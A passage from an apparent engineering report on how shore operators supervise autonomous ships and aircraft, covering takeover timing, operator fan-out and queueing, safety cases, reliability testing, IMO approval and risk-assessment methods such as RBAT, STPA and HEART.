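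Giving the operator more notice has the clearest support, at least when time is very short. Veitch and colleagues found better performance with 60 seconds' notice than with 20. But in cars, Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need, then get worse if the notice is unnecessarily long. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long the driver will take and adding a margin, instead of using the same warning time for every takeover.

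Porathe proposes something similar for ROCs. Each operator would have a readiness level with a maximum response time. Based on this time, the ship would alert an operator who was busy with another vessel earlier than one who was free. This could work well for a predicted change in the weather, but a ship cannot give earlier warning of a pump that fails suddenly.

Better displays should mainly shorten the time an operator needs to understand the situation. The simulator participants did better with decision support, although that result doesn't show which features helped. Porathe's proposed screen would appear with the alert and show the type of danger, the weather, the ship's analysis, its planned manoeuvre and the time left before the manoeuvre starts. The operator could accept the manoeuvre or click on an alternative. But a clear picture of a wrong plan can mislead, just as a fluent written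 explanation can. If the automation has mistaken a tug and its tow for two separate vessels, an experienced operator may spot the mistake, but a less experienced one may think the plan is safe.

Operators don't always need to steer by hand. Porathe suggests letting them set a heading and speed or move points on the planned route, because someone who seldom manoeuvres a ship may not be able to do it safely with a joystick. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project, which ran trials with maritime practitioners, also called for more work on ways for people to share their insight with the machine without taking full control. For instance, an operator could tell the ship that the buoy ahead marks divers and let it plan a wider path. Giving such instructions should be quicker than steering by hand and take less manual skill, but the automation must still work well enough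 to follow them.

Manual practice is the obvious answer to Bainbridge's argument about skill. Companies can provide it in simulators, where operators can practise handling rare faults repeatedly and make mistakes safely. They could also have operators handle the real ship on quiet stretches, which would preserve more of the ship's feel but add some risk to ordinary voyages. The experiments on shore operators described here were too short to show how fast skills fade or how much practice is enough. Interviews with five navigators on two partly automated ferries suggest that the practice should include unplanned takeovers. In *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the navigators described themselves as a "backup" that took control as the need arose. The nine technology designers in the same study gave little weight to such improvised skills except in the most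 controlled takeovers.

Active tasks could keep operators better informed between exceptions. IMO says watchkeeping duties should maintain attentiveness, and Porathe proposes mixing quiet ocean passages with port entries during a shift. Endsley and Kiris found that partial automation did less harm, which gives some support to this approach. The tasks need to concern the ships themselves, since paperwork would keep operators awake without informing them about the traffic. They also take time, so a company that adds many of them will save less labour than it hoped.

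Drills test whether people can work together, not only whether they can use the controls. IMO asks for crews and remote operators to train together for emergencies and system failures. In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa and colleagues staged a series of emergencies on an uncrewed river ferry, with professional rescuers and a simulated ROC operator. After a dummy fell overboard, the exercise went on to include a fire, an evacuation and a lost link to shore.

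The participants had calm water, good visibility and a briefing on the scenarios beforehand, but they had problems with coordination, communication, situational awareness and physical access. A cargo ship would lack the passenger who threw a lifebuoy and kept the dummy in sight. An unannounced drill at night would be a harder test and would show how long the operator took to notice the first alert.

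## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

An operator who can take over a ship in three minutes will still be late if they are busy with a problem on another ship. A company could prevent this by giving every operator a single vehicle, but it would then save very little. A desk staffed day and night takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and each person works perhaps 35 of them. With one ship per desk, the company therefore needs five people ashore for each ship. With three ships per desk it needs 1.7 per ship, with six 0.8 and with twelve 0.4. Kuwahara's plan would take three watchkeepers off each Japanese coastal ship, and staffing one desk per ship could use up most or all of that saving, depending on how many relief crew each position on board requires.

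A company gets most of the savings from the first few ships each person supervises. Going from one ship to three saves 3.3 salaries per ship, while going from six to twelve saves only 0.4.

The thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* cites research that found lower crew costs alone would not justify autonomous ships, but designing them only for cargo, with no provision for people, would make them viable. Ships that keep a crew on board can't save money that way, so their business case depends more on how many ships each operator supervises.

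### The fan-out model

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the *fan-out*. They derive it from two quantities. The *neglect time*, $NT$, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The *interaction effort*, $IE$, is roughly the time the person then has to spend on it. Each robot takes up a fraction $IE/(IE+NT)$ of the person's time, so the fan-out is

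$$FO = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}.$$

Suppose a ship runs for 10 hours between exceptions and each exception takes an operator 20 minutes. The fan-out is then $(20+600)/20 = 31$ ships. This is an upper limit, because the operator would have to work every minute of the shift, with each exception beginning exactly when the last one ended. A company that staffed its centre this way would have ships waiting for an operator almost all the time.

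Olsen and Goodrich point out other limits. A person who supervises more robots has more to remember about each, so every intervention takes longer. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, but it also gets less done, as would a cargo ship. People who don't trust a robot also intervene before they need to.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) develops the point about trust by distinguishing how long a robot can manage by itself from how long a person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. An operator who doubts the alerts and checks each ship for two minutes after every half hour unattended can supervise at most 16 ships, even if nothing goes wrong.

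The formula also leaves out waiting. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, distinguish three sources of delay. The operator needs time to understand and solve the problem, the vehicle may have to queue while the operator deals with others, and the operator may be slow to respond to a new situation. The first is already in the interaction effort. If $W$ stands for the other two, a simple version of the correction is

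$$N = 1 + \frac{NT}{IE + W}.$$

With 20 minutes of waiting per exception, the 31 ships become 16.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, tested the effect with simulated uncrewed aircraft. When they included waiting, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. It still fell by 36% in a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions. The same reductions would cut the 31 ships to about 10 and 20 respectively, though results from simulated aircraft may not hold for ships.

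### Waiting for a busy operator

How long does a ship wait? Keep the same invented figures, and assume that exceptions on different ships are unrelated, that most take less than 20 minutes and a few much longer, and that one operator handles them in order. Let $r = 20/600 = 1/30$ be the ratio of handling time to time between exceptions. With $N$ ships, the chance that a new exception finds the operator busy with another ship is

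$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \frac{(N-1)!}{(N-1-n)!}\, r^n}.$$

The sum runs over the number of other ships, $n$, that are already with the operator or in the queue.

| Ships | Time the operator is busy | Exceptions that have to wait | Average wait | Exceptions that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 6% | 1 minute | 5% |
| 6 | 19% | 16% | 4 minutes | 13% |
| 12 | 38% | 35% | 10 minutes | 29% |
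| 20 | 62% | 59% | 25 minutes | 53% |

In the earlier example of two approaching ships, the operator had five minutes to spare. If every exception were that urgent, an operator with three ships would be too late about once every three days. An operator with twelve ships would be too late about eight times a day, despite having nothing to do for more than half the shift.

Most exceptions are less urgent than a collision, so an operator who can interrupt one job for another can deal with the urgent ones first. If only one in ten were urgent, an operator supervising twelve ships would have about a 4% chance of already being busy with one urgent exception when another occurred. However, this requires the system to rank the exceptions correctly, and the operator has to return to the interrupted job later, perhaps after the situation has changed.

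Sharing ships between operators also shortens the wait. If two operators have six ships each, 13% of exceptions wait longer than five minutes. If they share all twelve and whoever is free handles the next one, that falls to about 3%. But each operator then has to be familiar with twelve ships.

### When every ship calls at once

Exceptions on different ships often have a common cause. A storm may cover the whole route, a satellite network may fail, or the company may have installed the same faulty software on every ship. If twelve ships each need 20 minutes of one operator's time at once, the last ship waits three hours and 40 minutes for help.

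If this happened once a month, it would raise the operator's average workload from 38% to less than 39%. Average workload is therefore the wrong basis for staffing. What matters is how many ships can call together and how long each can safely wait. Let $B$ be that safe waiting time and $S$ the time each exception takes. One operator can start on a first ship immediately and on another after every interval of $S$, so the number of operators, $m$, has to satisfy

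$$m \ge \frac{N}{1 + \lfloor B/S \rfloor},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For twelve ships and 20 minutes each, the results are as follows.

| How long each ship can safely wait | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 6 |
| 1 hour | 3 |
| 4 hours | 1 |

A fallback that lasts four hours instead of five minutes thus replaces eleven operators. But it has to last that long in the conditions that caused the problem, and a ship that can hold position all day in calm water may not manage an hour in a storm. Aircraft can't wait that long, and if a dozen automated Caravans lost their links at the same time, air traffic controllers would become the bottleneck.

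Reserve operators help only if they can start before the fallback runs out. Someone on call at home, an hour away, could help a ship that can wait two hours but not one that can wait only 30 minutes. A company could instead keep reserve operators in the building, doing work they can drop, such as planning or training. They would need to know the ships beforehand, because it would be hard to learn them during a storm.

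Storms are usually forecast, so the company can call in extra operators or keep some ships in port. In a satellite outage, extra operators can't reach the ships either until the link returns, when twelve ships may report at once. For software, the best protection is to install an update on one ship and wait before installing it on the others. If a fault does reach the whole fleet, diagnosing it once may solve it on every ship, which makes the queue shorter than the formula gives, although the fault may also have disabled the alerts.

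Staggering departures spreads out the work that a company can predict. Suppose each of twelve ships needs an operator's full attention for an hour as it enters port. If the ships arrive two hours apart, one desk can handle them all, but if they all arrive together on the same tide, the company needs twelve desks. Staggering also leaves fewer ships in the path of any one storm. Customers may not like it, particularly parcel companies, whose flights to small towns tend to leave together because the parcels reach the hub together.

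### What experiments have found

In the main experiment on ships, a simulator study by Veitch and colleagues, people supervising three vessels performed worse than people supervising one. The study had a factorial design with five factors of two settings each, and the researchers randomly assigned 32 participants to the 32 resulting combinations, an average of one person per combination. If they split the participants evenly, 16 supervised three vessels. That is a small sample for estimating how much worse people perform with three vessels, and the results don't show how they would perform with six or twelve.

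Each participant faced the two critical events one at a time, so queueing can't easily explain the poorer performance. Participants with three vessels probably knew less about the one that got into trouble. This explanation agrees with Cummings and Mitchell's finding that losing track of the situation causes more delay than queueing, and it suggests that the waiting times in the table are too low.

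Researchers have proposed higher numbers for ships in open sea. Zhang and Xu (2025) reviewed 100 studies on how clearly ship automation shows operators what it is doing. They discuss a concept in which one operator supervises six ships, along with doubts about it. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions, and said that most ROCs have one operator per vessel.

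More of the research concerns small drones. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) measured workload with a NASA questionnaire that asks people to rate things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The median scores were 66 and 72.5 in two simpler scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in two where several events coincided and at least one drone failed to respond correctly. The study can't separate the effects of the coinciding events and the failures, but an operator would often face both in a real emergency.

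NASA's first research on fitting uncrewed aircraft into ordinary airspace assumed that each pilot would have no more than one aircraft. Its requirements for detecting and avoiding other traffic, including those for displays and alerts, therefore did not cover a pilot with several aircraft, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018). NASA has since studied both one pilot with several aircraft and *m:N operations*, in which a team of $m$ pilots shares $N$ aircraft.

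How much a remote pilot has to communicate may matter more than how many aircraft the pilot supervises. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)*, a contractor's account of a 2025 meeting, reports that communication requirements were the main cause of changes in workload and performance in one set of m:N operations. This is a problem for Reliable's plans, because its remote pilot has to answer air traffic control on every flight. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) treats coordination between pilots and controllers as a queue.

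The earlier table can illustrate why. Suppose controllers call each aircraft an average of ten minutes after its last call, and each exchange takes 20 seconds. The ratio is again 1 to 30, so the same percentages apply, with seconds in place of minutes. When a controller called, a pilot with three aircraft would be busy with another call 6% of the time, and a pilot with twelve would be busy 35% of the time. Controllers expect an answer within seconds and may be trying to keep two aircraft apart, so even short waits matter. Sending instructions as text would help, since the pilot could see which one is most urgent.

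NASA and Wisk, a company developing pilotless air taxis, have simulated one person supervising three aircraft. According to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, the researchers recorded the supervisor's workload and situational awareness, how quickly the supervisor answered calls, and how long tasks were delayed. The delays are particularly useful because a company can compare them with the time available, which it can't do with a workload score.

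The queue formula leaves out the work of coordinating when pilots share a fleet. They have to agree on who is handling what and pass on what they know. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to study how this coordination grows with the operation. Supervisors have been given fewer aircraft in real flights than in simulations. Aerospace America reports that NASA's Langley centre flew five drones at once over its test grounds, but each human supervisor monitored only one. The researchers later simulated several aircraft per supervisor.

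### An engineer in Horten and a control room in Perth

In Massterly's three-ship trial, the person ashore did the chief engineer's job but did not navigate. Many engine faults develop slowly enough that an engineer can deal with another ship first, but a ferry crossing the bow needs a prompt response. The trial therefore supports sharing an engineer among three short-range ships with crews, but provides little evidence about whether one navigator could supervise three uncrewed ships.

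The engineer also needs a different display from the one on board. Workboat365 reports that Massterly and Kongsberg are working on dashboards that condense each ship's data, including a "traffic light" display that takes little attention. Condensing the data lets one person follow more ships, but an engineer who sees only a green light may miss a slow change that they would have noticed in the raw readings. Frikk Sandvik, who coordinates the project, said that changing procedures and building trust between sea and shore had taken more work than the technology.

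In Rio Tinto's control room in Perth, by contrast, a team shares the whole fleet. Dividing its 57 trains by the number of controllers on a shift would overstate how many trains one person can supervise, because response teams do much of the work after a stop and a stopped train can usually wait for them. Ships would come closest to this arrangement if they could anchor safely and had repair crews within reach along the coast.

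A team supervising many vehicles can also act on the wrong one, as the union alleges happened before the 2024 collision. More controllers would shorten the queue but wouldn't prevent that kind of mistake.

### Adding a second ship

IMO's code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Under paragraph 6.4.2, if a change after approval alters the ship's concept of operations (the document that describes how the ship works and who controls it), the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The code gives the example of a remote operations centre approved to control one ship, where adding a second may make it necessary to review the assumptions behind that approval. The government responsible for the ship may decide how much work this takes. Saying only that a review "may" be necessary seems weak, because a queue for the operator's attention first becomes possible with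 the second ship.

The staffing rules are firmer. The ROC should have a minimum safe manning document for each ship, setting out the staff needed to operate it. Under paragraph 5.9.4, an ROC with several ships should also draw up a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, since the separate documents could otherwise all rely on the same operator. Every government that issued one of the documents has to approve the plan, so the most cautious government can in effect limit the number of ships per operator for all of them.

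Under paragraph 5.9.6, staffing decisions should consider normal operation, degraded and fallback states, and emergencies. The paragraph does not specify whether to assume that these affect one ship at a time. A government could settle this when it approves the master plan by asking the company which events could affect all its ships at once, how long each ship could then wait for an operator, and how many operators could be at their desks within that time.

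## How can the handoff be shown to be reliable?

A company that tells a government how long its ships can wait for an operator will have to support that figure with evidence. It has to prove that the system detects every departure from nominal conditions, and that either the operator or the fallback then prevents harm. Strong evidence for one part of this claim doesn't make up for a gap in another, since even a well-practised operator can't help if the system fails to send an alert.

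### Setting out the argument

Engineers often present this kind of proof as a safety case. Under a British defence standard that helped spread the idea, the argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given use in a given environment. Massterly's record on the Oslofjord would therefore be weak support for sending the same ships into the North Sea.

Here is a sketch of a safety case for an uncrewed cargo ship.

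| What the company claims | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The ship detects every foreseeable exception early enough | Tests with deliberate faults; crews' notes of exceptions that raised no alert |
| The operator takes over within the time budget | Timed drills, including the slowest ones; a calculation of how often the operator is busy with another ship |
| The fallback works without help for as long as it has to | Full-scale trials in the worst permitted weather, run to the full duration |
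| No single cause defeats more than one of these | A list of shared power, sensors, software and cables; tests that cut each one |
| All of this stays true | Records from service; new tests after each software update or added ship |

The runaway BHP ore train shows why the details of a test matter. Its brakes released only after an hour, so an ordinary brake test would have seemed to show that the fallback worked.

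A safety case can also be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors, partly because of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A company that has already paid for its ships also has a reason to want them found safe, so someone with nothing to gain from approval should check its safety case for errors.

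Safety cases are widely used in aerospace but less familiar in shipping. *The transformation of maritime operations* (Molloy, 2025) suggests them as one way to comply with rules that set goals without prescribing the equipment, such as the IMO's code. It reports that unfamiliarity with such rules has delayed approvals, even for trials.

### The claim as a formula

A simple model shows how the parts of the claim combine. Let $\lambda$ be the number of exceptions per hour, $m$ the chance that the system misses an exception, $h$ the chance that the operator fails to take over successfully, and $f$ the chance that the fallback fails. Then

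$$\text{harm rate} = \lambda\,[\,m + (1-m)\,h f\,].$$

An exception does harm only if the system misses it, or if the system detects it but both the operator and the fallback then fail. The formula assumes that every missed exception does harm and that the failures are independent, so that the fallback is no more likely to fail when the operator does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one exception every 500 hours, with $m = 0.01$, $h = 0.1$ and $f = 0.01$. There would then be about 2.2 harmful events per 100,000 hours, or about one every five years for a ship that sails continuously. That rate would be unacceptable if the harm were serious. The table shows how different improvements would change it.

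| Improvement | Harmful events per 100,000 hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | – |
| Halve the failed takeovers, $h$ | 2.1 | 5% |
| Halve the failed fallbacks, $f$ | 2.1 | 5% |
| Halve the missed exceptions, $m$ | 1.2 | 45% |
| Halve the exceptions, $\lambda$ | 1.1 | 50% |

Better takeovers help so little because the fallback already prevents harm after 99 of every 100 failed takeovers, while nothing prevents it after a missed exception. Even an operator who never failed would reduce the harm by only 9%. With these numbers, a company should spend money on better detection, or on more reliable equipment that causes fewer exceptions, before spending more on operator training.

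That conclusion depends on the pessimistic assumption that every missed exception does harm. Fog can lift before it causes trouble, and another ship may turn away. If only one missed exception in ten did harm, the rate would fall to 0.4 per 100,000 hours, and halving $h$ would then cut it by 25%.

The formula also leaves out harm that an intervention causes. An operator may respond to a false alarm by switching off a system that was steering safely, and in the mining union's account of the 2024 collision in the Pilbara, a mistaken command from the control room sent a train into stationary wagons. A company that lowers its alert thresholds to reduce $m$ will get more unnecessary interventions, and the formula doesn't count any harm they cause.

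### When the operator and the fallback fail together

Independence is the more dangerous assumption, since one power failure can knock out both safeguards. Let $b$ be the share of detected exceptions whose cause defeats both the takeover and the fallback. The chance that both fail is then no longer $hf$ but

$$b + (1-b)\,hf.$$

With the other numbers unchanged, even a small $b$ makes a large difference.

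| Share of exceptions that defeat both | Harmful events per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.2 |
| 1 in 20 | 12.1 |

At one in 100, the total nearly doubles and harm after detected exceptions rises elevenfold. Halving $h$ would then reduce the total by only about 2%, because practice doesn't help operators when their commands can't reach the ship.

A less obvious common cause is that the operator sees the same information the machine uses. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) examined a design in which one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore look after three identical uncrewed ships. Industry experts listed the hazards in a two-day workshop. The researchers then built a *fault tree* for a collision, a diagram that traces the accident back through the combinations of failures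 that could cause it.

One of their main concerns was an object that the ship fails to detect. No alarm sounds, and an operator watching three ships may not notice the object. Even when an alarm does sound, the operator has largely the same sensor data as the software. If the software can't interpret an image because there is salt on the camera lens, the image may be no clearer to a person. To do better, the operator needs information that people can interpret and the software can't. An average $h$ measured on easy exceptions is therefore weak evidence about the hard ones, which the software hands over because it can't interpret them.

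Some safeguards create new common causes of failure. Øie and colleagues propose an emergency stop button ashore that puts the whole fleet into a fallback state. The button is useful if the operator falls ill or the centre has to close. But pressing it by mistake would stop three ships at once, possibly where one of them should not stop.

### What a clean record proves

If the chance of failure in each trial is $p$, the chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After $n$ trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below about $3/n$.

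To show that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 fails, a company needs about 3,000 takeovers without a failure. If a ship has one exception every 500 hours, that takes 1.5 million hours, or about 170 years of sailing by a single ship. The seven Norwegian and Japanese ships together would need about 24 years, and a fleet of 100 would need a little under two. If one takeover failed, the company would need about 4,700 in total.

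A system that only just met the standard would rarely pass. If one takeover in 1,000 failed, the company would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. The system has to be much better than the standard to have a reasonable chance of passing. If one takeover in 10,000 failed, the chance would be 74%.

These numbers also apply only in the favourable case where the trials are independent and resemble real service, and the system stays the same. Twelve alerts caused by the same bank of fog are not independent. A software update may make much of the earlier evidence irrelevant, and few companies would go 24 years without updating their software.

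The same rule applies to Joby's automated Caravan. If it had no accident in its 800 automated flight hours, that record shows with 95% confidence only that its accident rate is below about one in 270 hours. Nobody believes the aircraft is that dangerous, but the evidence that it is safer has to come from engineering analysis, because 800 hours are too few to show it.

Testing each part separately takes far fewer trials. About 30 clean takeovers show that $h$ is below 0.1, and about 300 clean fallbacks show that $f$ is below 0.01. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is roughly one in 1,000 or less. A combined test would need 3,000 trials to show the same thing. This reduction depends entirely on independence, which the 330 separate trials can't establish. For example, if every fallback test starts with a healthy power supply, those tests won't show what happens when the power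 fails.

The missed exceptions that dominate the model are harder to test. Showing that $m$ is below 0.01 takes about 300 exceptions without a miss, or 17 years of sailing by one ship. Someone or something other than the system must also check for misses, because the alarm log doesn't record them.

### Producing exceptions on purpose

Since real exceptions are rare, companies have to create them. A simulator is the quickest way. If each takeover lasts 20 minutes, 3,000 of them take 1,000 hours, and operators can practise collisions and fires that nobody would risk at sea. Engineers can also repeat a scenario with one detail changed, which helps them find software errors. But a simulator contains only what its programmers thought of. If they left out how rain streaks a camera lens, 3,000 simulated takeovers will not reveal that the ship misses small boats in the rain.

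Engineers can also inject faults into the real ship, for instance by disconnecting a radar or feeding in a false wind speed. This tests the real equipment, including its wiring and timing, and is probably the best way to find shared weaknesses. Cutting a power supply, for example, shows whether the transmitter and the thrusters lose power together. The method can't give a failure rate in service, because the engineers choose the faults and, as with a simulator, can't include one that nobody has thought of.

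Only unannounced drills show how long an operator takes to notice an alert. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and record whether the screener reacts. An ROC could show an operator a simulated alert during an ordinary watch, as long as the exercise cannot send commands to the real ship or hide a real alert.

Frequent drills change the operator's performance as well as measuring it. An operator who works 1,600 hours a year with one ship would face about three real exceptions in that time, so with monthly drills, four out of five alerts would be drills. This gives the operator more practice, so the measured $h$ holds only while the company keeps running the drills. The operator may also start to assume that each alert is a drill and respond more slowly to real ones.

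In *shadow operation*, the new system runs on a crewed ship without controlling it. The software records what it would have done, and an operator ashore may record when they would have taken over. Shadow operation is the most direct source for $\lambda$ and $m$ because the ship meets real weather and traffic, and the crew can write down exceptions that raised no alert. It provides much weaker evidence about takeovers because the ship follows the crew's decisions, not the operator's.

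### How a ship gets approved

The approval process in IMO's code combines several of these methods. It has five steps, which may overlap:

1. The company develops a preliminary design, with a description of how the ship will work and a first assessment of the risks.
2. The government responsible for the ship approves that design, along with a plan for testing it.
3. The company carries out tests and simulations.
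4. The government gives final approval, after checking that the results match what the company set out to prove.
5. The ship operates, and the company repeats the affected part of the work when something important changes.

The test plan has to cover wrong and unexpected inputs, the ship's reaction to faults, and its fallback states. The tests should not introduce new hazards. Simulation is allowed but should not replace full-scale testing. Remote operators should take part in realistic trials before certification, and the documents should contain enough information to evaluate their workload.

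A ship can start sailing before final approval under a provisional certificate, limited to an area and a period set by the government. During testing, it should have extra layers of protection, such as a different way of operating from the final one. The company can also use this period to collect the exceptions it needs. It should plan to keep the records for longer than the code's minimum of 30 days, because a continuously sailing ship with one exception every 500 hours would have only one or two in a 30-day log.

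IMO's standard for approval is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but its code gives no figure for that level. A fair comparison would require data on how often crews now prevent accidents. Those data are missing, as they are for the airline pilots whose rescues leave no record. A government could therefore approve two similar ships using quite different estimates of how often a conventional crew prevents accidents.

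### Assessing risk without probabilities

EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, paid the classification society DNV to develop a Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) that national authorities can use to judge early designs. IMO lists RBAT among the possible methods. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) explains that RBAT doesn't estimate how often a dangerous failure begins because many such failures come from mistakes in the software or its requirements, whose likelihood is very hard to determine.

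Analysts go through the ship's functions and ask how each could go wrong. They combine eight types of unsafe condition, such as a command that comes too late, with six types of cause, such as a random hardware failure. This gives 48 combinations per function, though analysts can skip any that are harmless or repeat another case. For the rest, they judge how bad the outcome could be, how often the ship is in a place where it could happen, and how effective the protection is.

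A less severe accident can carry more risk after safeguards than a more severe one. Kvinnesland and colleagues compare hitting another ship with hitting a kayak. A low speed limit in harbour makes the ship collision much less dangerous, but a slow ship can still kill a kayaker. Radar may also miss the kayak, so no collision alarm sounds. The kayak can therefore need more attention, even though a ship collision could kill more people and the ship meets other ships more often than kayaks.

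RBAT has strict rules on independence. A person or software agent can't count as the supervisor of its own actions. A second layer of protection must be able to handle the original problem as if the first had done nothing. If an operator appears in several layers, analysts can count at most one layer for each independent way the operator has to detect the problem. For example, three separate controls count as one layer if the operator would learn of the problem from a single radar.

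Under supervision by exception, which RBAT calls passive human supervision, some of this protection disappears. In one of the method's examples, a ship is following a bad voyage plan towards the shore. The ship's own avoidance system may stop it. If it doesn't, an operator may notice the danger on the cameras, radar or chart. The last protection is a grounding alarm that prompts the operator, and the ship holds position if nobody responds in time. An operator who is waiting for an alert can't provide the second of these protections. Kvinnesland and colleagues say that passive supervision may lower the rated effectiveness of the protection by one level in many scenarios.

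Avoiding made-up probabilities is more honest than claiming, without evidence, that a software error occurs once in a million hours. But the method relies heavily on the judgment of analysts, who decide yes or no whether a layer of protection qualifies, often before the detailed design exists. A rating of "high" is also harder to disprove from experience at sea than a predicted failure rate. The method seems best suited to finding weaknesses in a design, and the company still needs tests to show that it has fixed them.

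RBAT's list of unsafe conditions closely resembles that of *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method from the American engineer Nancy Leveson that IMO also cites. STPA starts with a map of who controls what, including people and companies as well as machines. For each command, analysts then ask whether it could be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For AutoHaul's on-site override, asking whether it could be dangerous to give the command would lead to the case the union describes, in which a controller sends it to a train with no driver. A search for broken parts might miss this case, because every component could be working perfectly.

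### Can a shore centre support the claim?

The BOAUT project examined whether autonomous ships supported by an ROC can be shown to be as safe as crewed ones. KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm carried it out with Carmenta, Undheim Systems and Vindö Marin, according to KTH's *Assuring autonomous ships can operate as safely as manned ships*. The University of York describes the research question as how operators ashore can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time to act.

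Deciding when to intervene is harder than spotting that a ship has left its planned route, because an autonomous ship is supposed to leave the route when it detects a hazard. An operator who sees the ship turn has to work out whether it is avoiding something or has made a mistake. If they interrupt a correct manoeuvre, they may cause a collision.

Based on its trials, the project called for ways to let operators share their insight without taking full control. A company could not put that result into a safety case as a value of $h$. Even with no failures, it would take about 30 trials to show that $h$ is below 0.1.

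An ROC could help more by reducing $m$. A program ashore might compare the ship's track with coastal radar or reports from other vessels, and alert the operator when they disagree. If it caught half the exceptions the ship missed, it would cut the harm in the earlier example by 45%. The program would need its own sources of data, or it would repeat many of the ship's mistakes.

### Targets for trains and aircraft

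Railway signalling engineers assign each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail dangerously. A function at SIL 1 should fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so the limit at SIL 4 is once in 100 million hours. Testing can't show that a function meets the SIL 4 limit, because that would take 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 34,000 years of operation by one machine.

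The standards therefore set working methods for each level, with more independent checking and stricter software design and testing at higher levels. Engineers can calculate the rate of random hardware failures from the known reliability of the parts, but linking careful software work to a particular failure rate is mostly a matter of judgement. Careful work surely helps, but it is hard to show that the extra effort at SIL 4 makes software ten times safer than at SIL 3.

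A SIL also applies to a technical function, not to the whole operation. Automatic train protection can meet its target and still enforce a mistaken movement authority. The safety case for a driverless railway therefore has to cover the control room staff and the teams who recover stopped trains, to whom a SIL does not apply.

Aviation has the strictest target. For airliners, a failure that would cause a crash should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure should be able to cause a crash. Smaller aircraft may have less demanding targets. Engineers work out how serious each failure would be, then decide how rare it has to be and how much rigour the software needs. The main software standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives at its highest level and 26 at level D, the lowest level with any. Among other things, programmers have to trace each requirement to the code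 that implements it and the tests that check it.

This works badly for machine learning. A program that has learned to recognise aircraft from thousands of pictures has no line of code for "recognise a glider", so there is nothing to trace. In November 2025, EASA proposed guidance on making such software trustworthy, but it covered only systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, and left more autonomous systems for later. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have also been preparing an industry standard for developing machine learning for aircraft. Much of this work requires developers to show that their training data covers the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

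Aviation engineers also treat pilots differently from equipment. FAA and EASA guidance for large aircraft lets them assume that the crew will deal with a failure if there is a clear warning, enough time and no need for exceptional skill. The guidance describes assigning probabilities to crew errors as unfeasible. In the model, $h$ is close to zero when the task meets these conditions and one when it doesn't. This assumption is reasonable for two trained pilots already in the cockpit and paying attention, but much harder to justify for a remote pilot who was busy with another aircraft.

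### Putting a number on the operator

The nuclear industry has long estimated how often people will fail at a task. In one widely used method, HEART, which Jeremy Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, the analyst picks the closest match from a list of general tasks, each with a basic chance of failure. The analyst then looks for conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect, and the analyst judges how much of it applies:

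$$h = h_0 \times [(E_1 - 1)\,a_1 + 1] \times [(E_2 - 1)\,a_2 + 1] \times \dots$$

Here $h_0$ is the basic chance, $E$ is the maximum effect of a condition, and $a$ is the share of that effect that applies, from 0 to 1.

For a takeover, an analyst might start from the task of restoring a system to its original state by following a procedure, for which $h_0$ is 0.003. An unfamiliar situation can multiply this by up to 17, and a shortage of time by up to 11. If the analyst judges that half of the first effect and a fifth of the second apply, the multipliers are 9 and 3, and $h$ is about 0.08. A colleague who judges that half of each effect applies would get about 0.16, and one who chooses a fifth of each would get about 0.04.

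All three could defend their choices, and the results differ by a factor of four. Researchers have tested such disagreement by asking teams of analysts to predict how nuclear crews would perform in a simulator at Halden in Norway. The predictions varied considerably, even between teams using the same method. The basic figures also fit shipping poorly. Nuclear operators work in a staffed control room on a plant they know well, whereas the operator of a fleet may first have to find out which ship needs attention.

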